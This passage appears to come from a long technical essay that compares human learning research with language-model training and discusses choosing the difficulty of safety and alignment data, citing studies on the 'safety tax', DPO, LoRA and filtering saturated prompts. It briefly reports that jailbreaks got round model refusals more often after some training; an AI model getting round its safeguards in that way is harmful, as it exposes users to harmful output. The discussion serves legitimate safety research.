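In the wiring study, researchers followed the same trainees as they gained experience, so the reversal can't come from comparing different kinds of people. The geometry study had only 21 students in each group, so its estimates are rough. The circuits study, with 122 students, found a much smaller benefit for novices than the geometry study did, but a reversal of about the same size for more expert learners.

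A negative effect in the table means that experts learned less from the guided method than from the alternative, not that the guided lesson made them worse. The researchers made tasks easier by giving learners more help, not by choosing problems they could already solve more often.

Language models can do even worse when they learn from worked solutions. When Qu and colleagues trained a capable model to copy human-written solutions, its accuracy on AIME fell well below its starting level. This resembles expertise reversal, but working memory is unlikely to be the cause. Training on the solutions shifts the model's weights towards someone else's way of writing them, whereas a person can read a redundant example and ignore it.

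In *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues combined 8,776 effect sizes and found almost no average relationship between how much people knew beforehand and how much of the remaining material they learned. The relationship varied widely between studies, from strongly negative to strongly positive.

### The 85 percent rule

Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, calculated the difficulty at which a certain kind of learner improves fastest. The learner sorts stimuli into two categories, for example by judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Its evidence contains random noise, and it learns by gradient descent, adjusting itself in whatever direction most reduces its error rate.

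Let $z$ be how easy the stimulus is, such as the share of dots that drift together, and let $q$ be the learner's skill, defined as one divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The learner makes a mistake when the noise outweighs the evidence, so its error rate is

$$E=F(-qz)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the noise in standard units. If $f$ is the matching bell curve, a small gain in skill lowers the error rate at the rate

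$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial q}=z\,f(qz)\;\propto\; z\,e^{-q^2z^2/2}$$

The best difficulty is the value of $z$ that maximizes this. Setting the derivative with respect to $z$ to zero gives $1-q^2z^2=0$, so $qz=1$. The error rate is then $F(-1)\approx 0.1587$, or about 84% accuracy, rounded to 85 in the name of the rule. A more skilled learner needs harder stimuli, but the best error rate stays the same. That rate does depend on the noise distribution. Laplace and Cauchy noise, which have more extreme values, give best accuracies of about 82% and 75%.

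The RLVR signal, $p(1-p)$, instead peaks at a pass rate of one half, because it measures the effect of a small increase in the score that decides whether the model succeeds. In Wilson and colleagues' model, skill multiplies the evidence, so greater skill would not help at 50% accuracy, where the dots have no overall direction. The best stimulus contains enough evidence for extra skill to matter but is still hard enough to cause mistakes.

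The two arguments can be put side by side by writing the RLVR score as $u=qz$, with $p=\sigma(u)$. The benefit of extra skill is then proportional to

$$p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which peaks at a pass rate of about 82%. Most of the difference between the two optima therefore comes from the assumption about how training changes the learner. The table shows each signal as a percentage of its own maximum:

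| Accuracy | Learning speed under the 85 percent rule | RLVR signal, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 60% | 40 | 96 |
| 75% | 89 | 75 |
| 84% | 100 | 54 |
| 95% | 70 | 19 |
| 99% | 26 | 4 |

At 95% accuracy, Wilson and colleagues' learner still improves at 70% of its best speed, while the RLVR signal falls to 19% of its maximum. Neither the learning speed nor the signal ever becomes negative, so neither argument implies that easy practice makes a learner worse.

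The tasks also differ in what a 50% success rate means, since guessing achieves it when there are two options, but a model that solves half of its open-ended mathematics problems already has real skill. An error in a two-way choice also reveals the right answer, while a wrong answer to 17 × 24 rules out only that answer. Wilson and colleagues simulated a model of how monkeys learn the dot task from rewards of 1 and 0, and it too learned fastest at about 85% accuracy, so using rewards instead of correct labels doesn't seem to explain the different optimum.

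They also trained small neural networks to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, or as high or low. Test accuracy was best when they kept training accuracy near 85% by making the task harder as the network improved, and it differed by around 10% between the best and worst settings. With Gaussian noise, skill grows as the square root of training time if the error rate is constant, but eventually no faster than the square root of the logarithm of training time if the difficulty is fixed. Going from 100 to 10,000 steps would multiply skill by about 10 at a constant error rate, but by at most about 1.4 at a fixed difficulty.

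Wilson and colleagues did not test the rule on people. They point out that it wouldn't apply to an ideal learner that remembers everything and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, because the order of the examples would not affect the learner's final beliefs.

### Errors followed by correction

People sometimes remember an answer better if they first guess wrong. Kornell, Hays and Bjork tested this with six experiments in *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning* (2009). In two of them, they asked general-knowledge questions about invented facts, such as which treaty ended a war that never happened, so nobody could know the answer. Some participants guessed before seeing the answer, while others saw the question and answer together. In the other four experiments, participants saw a word such as "whale" and guessed which loosely related word was paired with it, in this case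 "mammal". The researchers left out the few correct guesses. With both kinds of material, people remembered the right answers better after guessing wrong.

Richland, Kornell and Kao found a similar benefit with a longer text in *The pretesting effect* (2009). In five experiments, some participants tried to answer questions about an essay on vision before reading it, while others got extra reading time instead. Those who had tried the questions did better later, even on the ones they had got wrong. The researchers highlighted the important passages for both groups to check that the benefit didn't come merely from the questions drawing attention to those passages.

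*When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study* (Hays, Kornell and Bjork, 2012) found that wrong guesses helped when the answer followed immediately but generally not when it came later. *Making Related Errors Facilitates Learning, but Learners Do Not Know It* (Huelser and Metcalfe, 2012) found that they helped with related word pairs but not with unrelated ones. One explanation that would fit both results is that guessing brings related ideas to mind, and a right answer related to the guess can then connect to them.

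Confidence makes errors easier to correct. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia is more likely to remember the correction than someone who guessed Sydney. Butterfield and Metcalfe described this hypercorrection effect in 2001, and Metcalfe reviewed the later evidence in *Learning from Errors* (2017). Surprise is one likely reason, because people pay more attention when a confident answer turns out to be wrong. They also tend to be confident about subjects they know well, where the right answer is easier to take in. In the review, Metcalfe stresses that errors help when corrective feedback follows, especially feedback that examines the reasoning behind the mistake.

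Productive failure applies the same idea to whole lessons. Students first try to solve a problem that needs a concept they haven't learned, and usually fail. The teacher then explains the concept, often by comparing the students' attempts with the standard solution. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 53 studies, with 166 comparisons between this order and the usual one of instruction first. Students who tried the problem first did better by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The advantage reached 0.58 in lessons that closely followed the principles of productive failure. Children in grades 2 to 5, however, did better with instruction first.

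Sinha and Kapur also estimate an effect of 0.87 after correcting for publication bias. Such corrections usually make an effect smaller, because studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. The uncorrected estimate is safer to rely on.

### When errors do harm or no good

Baddeley and Wilson (1994), in *When Implicit Learning Fails*, compared 16 people who had amnesia with 16 young and 16 older adults who did not. Participants learned a list of words from their opening letters. In one condition they guessed each word before hearing it, which produced many errors, and in the other they heard it straight away. Guessing hurt learning much more in the people with amnesia than in the others.

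Baddeley and Wilson argue that people need conscious memory to get rid of errors. Saying a wrong word makes it more likely to come to mind again, so someone who can't remember the correction tends to repeat the mistake. For this reason, memory clinics often teach patients in small steps that prevent mistakes.

Other people's errors can also confuse beginners. In *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples*, Große and Renkl (2007) used worked examples to teach university students to solve probability problems. Some students saw only correct solutions, while others saw both correct and incorrect ones. Seeing both helped students with more prior knowledge solve unfamiliar problems, but students with less prior knowledge did better with only correct solutions. Marking where the errors were helped the less knowledgeable students.

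The average benefit of wrong examples is small. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared wrong examples with correct examples or ordinary problem solving. The average effect was 0.136 standard deviations, with larger effects when the lesson explained the error or prompted learners to explain it themselves. The order may also matter. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects*, a guide for medical teachers, cites evidence that novices learn better when they see correct examples before wrong ones.

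Failure can also make people stop paying attention. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five studies with 1,674 participants. Participants answered questions with two options and then learned whether they were right, which revealed the correct answer in either case. Yet people who had been wrong did worse on a later test. They learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes, which suggests that they learned less from their own failures because failing was unpleasant.

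Kornell and colleagues compared a wrong guess with reading the answer, while Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach compared being wrong with being right, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's participants also had to work out the correct answer from knowing they had been wrong. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2022) replicated the effect in *Failure to Learn From Failure Is Mitigated by Loss-Framing and Corrective Feedback*, and found that it was weaker when the feedback gave the right answer.

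### Human errors and rejected responses

A rejected response in a preference pair resembles a corrected error, because the model receives a wrong answer together with a better one. But in nearly all the experiments on people, researchers measured how well participants learned the right answer and did not train them to make the wrong one less likely. DPO directly trains the model to make the rejected response less likely, which can also lower the probability of correct steps that the two responses share. The human evidence therefore supports training on the right answer after an attempt more than it supports making wrong answers less likely. Pang, Yuan and colleagues found that DPO worked much better on mathematics when they added a supervised loss on the chosen solution, which is consistent with this conclusion.

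Making the error oneself also affects people and models differently. In Kornell and colleagues' experiments, guessing brought related ideas to mind just before people saw the answer. In DPO on a fixed dataset, the model doesn't attempt the problem before each update. The same rejected text has the same effect on the weights whether the model wrote it earlier or another model did.

It matters whether the model would be likely to write the rejected response. A wrong guess helps people learn when it relates to the answer. In models, Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect suggests that lowering the probability of a very unlikely response mostly strengthens whatever the model already favours. Both are reasons to use the learner's own errors, but they are unrelated.

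DPO has no built-in counterpart to hypercorrection. If each response is a single token, the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between the scores the model gives them. The first DPO update therefore raises the chosen token's score and lowers the rejected token's score by the same amount, however confident the model was. SFT on the right answer comes closer because it lowers each wrong token's score in proportion to its probability, so it lowers the score of a wrong token with a probability of 0.9 nine times as much as that of one with a probability of 0.1.

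Prior knowledge affects both students and models, again for different reasons. Große and Renkl's less knowledgeable students may have struggled to explain why a solution was wrong, or even to recognise that it was. A preference pair always labels the better response, so a model can't confuse the two in that way. But the model may still be unable to represent the difference between them, as Gao and colleagues argue about small models and long sums.

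A preference pair gives very little explanation. If the rejected solution to 17 × 24 contains 340 + 78 = 418, a teacher would point to the 78 and ask what 17 × 4 is. DPO uses only the information that the other solution is better, and applies it to every token. Step-DPO, which trains only on the first wrong step, is more like marking the error for a student. It shows the model where the mistake is but not why it is wrong, and Alemdag and colleagues found that explanation is what helps.

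Two of the human failures don't carry over to models. A model has no self-esteem to protect, so it has no equivalent of the loss of attention that Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach observed. It also doesn't strengthen an error by producing it, as Baddeley and Wilson's patients did. Like them, it has no memory of having been corrected, but it changes only when training updates it, and the update can make the error less likely. Only training that copies the model's answers without checking them would carry the same risk.

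Bjork and Bjork note that recalling one piece of information makes competing information harder to recall later. Similarly, making a language model more likely to give one answer leaves less probability for the others. In people, the interference is mostly among related memories, but in a model it can also affect problems that look unrelated.

The analogy with human errors is weakest for easy prompts. A model that solves a problem 99 times in 100 makes few mistakes of its own to learn from. A developer who wants a preference pair for that problem has to search for a rare failure, take a wrong answer from another model, or label a correct answer as rejected. The trained model may hardly ever give the other model's wrong answer, and a correct answer labeled as rejected contains no error to explain.

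## Choosing the difficulty of alignment training data

### Why alignment data tends to be easy

In some preference pairs, anyone can pick the better answer from its first few words without solving a problem. For example, when a user asks for help writing a threatening letter, one answer declines in a sentence and the other writes the letter. When a customer complains about a late parcel, one answer apologises and the other insults them. Developers have good reasons to collect such pairs, because raters agree on them and they cost little to produce. The prompts are often easy for chat models too, since most have already learned to refuse plainly harmful requests.

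*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested safety pairs in which GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. These pairs were so easy that the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell the two kinds of answer apart. Six models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters learned safety better from pairs in which both answers were their own. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, succeeded more often after training on the GPT-4o pairs. The models had probably learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. Easy pairs can therefore fail to teach the intended behaviour, regardless of their effect on reasoning.

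### The Safety Tax study

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety training degrades a model that reasons at length. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, the model's thinking is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other, a sample from SafeChain, the answer follows long reasoning about the request.

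The table gives the results in percent. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and the last column is the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| then short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
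| then reasoned safety answers | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

Training on the short refusals left the model worse on all three tests than it had been before it learned to reason. Two other 32-billion-parameter models each lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on short refusals, compared with 1 and 8 points after training on reasoned answers.

This result comes from supervised training, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The two datasets also differ in more than difficulty. DirectRefusal teaches a model to stop thinking after one sentence, which would ruin its answers to AIME problems regardless of how easy the harmful requests were. The model trained on reasoned answers was also much less safe than the one trained on short refusals, so it may have lost less reasoning ability partly because the training changed it less.

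### The same easy data at a lower cost

Later experiments kept the easy requests but avoided most of the loss in reasoning. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on DirectRefusal, and its average on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they had the model rewrite the dataset's thoughts and refusals in its own words before training on them, the average fell only to 48.7%. After this training, 96.3% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after training on the original data.

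Xie and colleagues attribute the original loss to the gap between the training text and how the model writes. Rewriting the text also replaced one fixed thought with varied ones, which may also have helped. Adding reasoning to the safety data does not reliably prevent such a loss. Training on R1-ACT, a dataset with structured steps for assessing the harm of each request, lowered the average to 21.1%, almost as far as training on the short refusals did.

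Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, left the DirectRefusal data unchanged and restricted the update. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. With $r=1$, the correction can change the layer's output in only one direction. Three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters became about as safe as with full fine-tuning, and their mathematics, science and coding scores stayed close to their original scores.

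The learning rate may also matter. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both used $5\times10^{-5}$. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, used a tenth of that rate to train a 7-billion-parameter model on STAR-1, a dataset of reasoned safety answers. The model's AIME 2024 score rose slightly, from 46.3% to 46.9%. When Xie and colleagues trained on the same dataset, their model's average score fell from 57.8% to 40.7%, but they used a different model and different tests.

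### Safety training with preferences

Jia and colleagues also tried contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), which is a preference method, and reinforcement learning with a reward model. CPO and the SFT runs in the table used the R2D-R1 dataset, while reinforcement learning used the prompts from STAR-1. Scores are in percent.

| | DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 7B, GPQA | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, GPQA |
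|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 46.3 | 49.2 | 74.2 | 59.5 |
| SFT | 39.6 | 46.5 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| CPO | 41.7 | 47.9 | 68.3 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.5 | 49.7 | 75.2 | 58.3 |

Preference training lowered all four scores, but less than SFT on the same data did. Reinforcement learning did little or no harm. In *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning with a simple safety reward likewise lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score across mathematics, coding and knowledge tests by only about 4 points, and a 14-billion-parameter model's by about 1 point.

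DPO had more mixed effects in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025). Pairs that favoured safe answers lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 75.4% to 62.6% on GSM8K and from 27.6% to 22.9% on MATH. Pairs that favoured helpful answers lowered the scores about as much, to 60.0% and 22.3%, so the loss isn't specific to refusals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost about a point or less with either kind of pair. It also didn't become safer, as its rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench test rose from 13.8% to 18.3%, so the training may have had little effect.

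None of these experiments compares easy safety prompts with hard ones. They give developers more reason to control the size of the update and the source of the text than to avoid easy requests.

### Estimating difficulty in a pool of 10,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has 10,000 alignment prompts, including harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and ordinary questions. The model answers each prompt several times, and a judge accepts or rejects each answer using written criteria. The numbers in this example are invented, except those that follow from probability theory.

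The first task is to estimate each prompt's pass rate $p$. With $n$ samples, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$:

| True pass rate | Standard error, 8 samples | Standard error, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

If all eight answers to a prompt are acceptable, its true pass rate could plausibly be as low as 0.69, the 95% lower confidence bound. With 32 acceptable answers out of 32, the bound rises to 0.91.

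Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how much such errors matter. They labeled each of 1,023 MATH problems as hard if a model with half a billion parameters solved it in at most 10% of its attempts. They then measured agreement between independent labelings as the number of problems labeled hard in both, divided by the number labeled hard in at least one. They estimate an agreement of 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Measured agreement was 0.80 with 32 attempts and 0.88 with 128, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take 242.

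How a developer combines samples matters too. Pooling 128 samples into one estimate gave an agreement of 0.88, while splitting them into four blocks and requiring all four to agree gave 0.79. Chakma and colleagues also rechecked the problems that Chen, He and Zhao had called unlearnable and found that the model did improve on them, at about a third of the rate for learnable problems. The unlearnable set contained either 74 or 228 problems, depending on how they combined five training runs.

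Their cut-off is at the hard end of the scale, but the same calculation works at the easy end. In the invented pool, the developer sets a prompt aside as saturated if all 8 answers pass, or, with 32 samples, if at least 31 pass:

| True pass rate | Prompts | Set aside with 8 samples | Set aside with 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 4,614 | 4,797 |
| 0.90 | 2,000 | 861 | 313 |
| 0.60 | 1,500 | 25 | 0 |
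| 0.20 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,500 | 5,110 |

With 8 samples, the developer wrongly sets aside 886 prompts that the model still fails at least 10% of the time. With 32, the number falls to 313. Agreement between two independent labelings of the saturated set would be about 0.73 with 8 samples and 0.84 with 32.

The developer can get the same result with about 257,000 answers instead of 320,000 by first sampling 8 answers per prompt, then drawing 24 more only where at least 7 passed or none did. This misses no prompt with 31 passes in 32, because any such prompt must have at least 7 passes in its first 8 answers.

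Better labels may not produce a better model. Chakma and colleagues trained models with one of two versions of the hard set removed. Removing one version took away five times as much usable training signal as removing the other, but the models differed in accuracy by less than a point, a difference too small for the experiment to detect. There is therefore a strong case for using 32 samples to identify easy prompts, but it is unproven that doing so improves training.

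The second task is to estimate each pair's margin, which is how much higher the judge rates the chosen response than the rejected one. Suppose repeated ratings of one response vary with a standard deviation of 1 on a ten-point scale. With $n$ ratings of each response, the standard error of the margin is $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.5 for 8 ratings and 0.25 for 32. A measured margin of 0.5 could easily be due to chance with 8 ratings, but probably isn't with 32. More ratings don't correct a consistent bias in the judge.

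### Turning the pool into training data

**Setting aside the saturated prompts** removes 5,110 prompts and leaves 4,890. For reinforcement learning, the variance argument and developers' own filters support this step well as a way to save computing. The evidence from safety training is weaker. When Sun, Liu and colleagues dropped trivial prompts and drew mostly from medium-difficulty ones, reward rose steadily, whereas training on randomly chosen prompts never stabilized. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping trivial prompts, since a random sample also contains very hard ones.

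Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, applied a similar filter to preference training. They sampled five answers to each of 3,000 harmful requests and kept only the requests whose safety scores varied for both the thinking and the final answer. This left 877 to 1,565 requests, depending on the model. A 7-billion-parameter model's rate of unsafe final answers still fell from 59.9% to 1.1%, and its average on four reasoning tests rose from 52.2% to 57.2%. However, Yun and colleagues don't show that keeping the other requests would have done harm.

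**The developer keeps some easy prompts for rehearsal.** It returns 500 of the saturated prompts to training and adds some ordinary mathematics and coding problems. Models can forget what they have already learned, and a small amount of review helped in earlier reinforcement learning experiments. Pairs of two good answers would risk likelihood displacement, so it is safer to use these prompts to keep the model close to the reference model. Yun and colleagues did this with a penalty on harmless requests. Without the penalty, their model complied with 37.2% of the harmless requests in one test, rather than 74.4%, and its reasoning scores dropped markedly.

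When Sun, Liu and colleagues removed reasoning problems from their safety training, the model's score fell from 93.1% to 90.6% on MATH-500 and from 33.7% to 30.1% on a coding test. Those drops are only about 12 problems on MATH-500 and 6 on the coding test, so they could partly be due to chance. Yun and colleagues' result supports rehearsal more strongly.

In the invented pool, about 263 prompts get no acceptable answer in 32 attempts, which leaves 4,627. The developer should set the unsolved prompts aside and retest them after training instead of deleting them. In Chakma and colleagues' experiment, a model given 128 more attempts solved 116 of 218 apparently unrewarded problems at least once.

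For each remaining prompt, the developer pairs an acceptable answer with an error, both written by the model being trained. Wang and colleagues' results support this for safety across all six models, but they tested resistance to jailbreaks on only 100 prompts and did not test mathematics. In their GPT-4o pairs, only the rejected answers came from the model being trained, and that wasn't enough, so the chosen answers should come from it too. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) similarly argues that the usual safety pairs reinforce refusals the model would be unlikely to write itself. If a model rarely refuses on its own, *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a way to steer it towards refusal while it writes the training examples.

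**Reviewers can check the labels on hard pairs.** Suppose 1,027 pairs have a margin below 0.5. Reviewers confirm 650 labels, reverse 200 and drop 177 pairs with no clear difference, leaving 4,450 pairs for training. Correcting suspect labels raised win rates by less than a point in the chat experiments, so the expected benefit is small.

Checking a judge's accuracy is more important when it has to read a model's thinking. Yun and colleagues compared six automatic judges with human labels on 100 responses. All six were less accurate on the thinking than on the final answer, by 5 to 24 percentage points. GPT-4o, the best of them, was 90% accurate on final answers and 85% on thinking.

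**Adding a supervised term on the chosen response** greatly improved DPO on mathematics in one careful comparison, though it lowered chat scores in another. The term needs extra care with short refusals because it divides by response length, so each token of a 20-token refusal gets ten times the weight of a token in a 200-token solution. If the refusals are stock ones from another source, the term would nearly repeat the training that damaged reasoning in the Safety Tax study. Xie and colleagues' results suggest using refusals in the model's own words.

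### Deciding when to stop

The developer also needs a test of hard reasoning that shares no problems with the training data. Suppose it has 400 problems, and the model answers each one 32 times at every checkpoint. The sampling error in the change in pass@1 between two checkpoints is then at most about 0.6 points, compared with 3.5 points for one answer per problem. The same answers give pass@16. If $c$ of the 32 answers to a problem are right, the estimate for that problem is

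$$1-\binom{32-c}{16}\bigg/\binom{32}{16}$$

A problem solved once in 32 attempts counts as 0.5, and an unsolved one counts as 0. Before training starts, the developer decides to stop if either score falls by more than 2 points. The invented results, in percent, might be:

| Updates | Unsafe answers | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60.0 | 85.0 |
| 50 | 12 | 60.3 | 85.2 |
| 100 | 6 | 59.8 | 84.6 |
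| 150 | 5 | 58.9 | 82.0 |

The developer would keep the checkpoint at 100 updates. Going by pass@1 alone, the developer would have had no reason to stop training, even though the model was losing the ability to solve problems it solved only occasionally. The developer should check the choice on a second held-out test, because the best of several checkpoints tends to look better than it is.

The evidence for this step is stronger than the evidence for any choice of difficulty range. The SimPO experiments showed how much a higher learning rate can hurt reasoning, and a held-out test would detect such a loss whatever its cause.

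### Could dropping easy cases weaken the behaviour?

A 99% pass rate is excellent for school arithmetic but may be unacceptable for requests to help build a weapon, since the model would fail 10,000 times in a million such requests. Training on plain requests may also teach the model a rule it needs in harder cases, so a prompt it almost always passes could still help it resist a jailbreak. A filter that removes such prompts to save computing does not account for the remaining failures or this possible benefit.

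Several results suggest that a model needs few easy examples once it has learned a behaviour. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to restore effective refusals in a reasoning model. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, training on 40% of the safety data worked about as well as training on all of it. But neither experiment specifically removed the easy examples, and a model that has never learned to refuse may need many more.

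A direct test would train three copies of the same model for the same number of updates. The first would train on the whole pool, the second on the pool without the saturated prompts, and the third on the pool with only 500 saturated prompts kept for rehearsal. Researchers would then test all three on new prompts similar to the saturated ones, on jailbreak versions of those prompts, and on harmless requests that resemble them. They would repeat the tests after a later round of reinforcement learning, when forgetting might appear.

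The tests would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, researchers need about 2,300 independent answers from each model. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 answers without a single failure. Until someone runs such a test, a developer should base the cut-off on the harm a failure would do as well as on the pass rate, and keep easy prompts in training where even rare failures would be serious.
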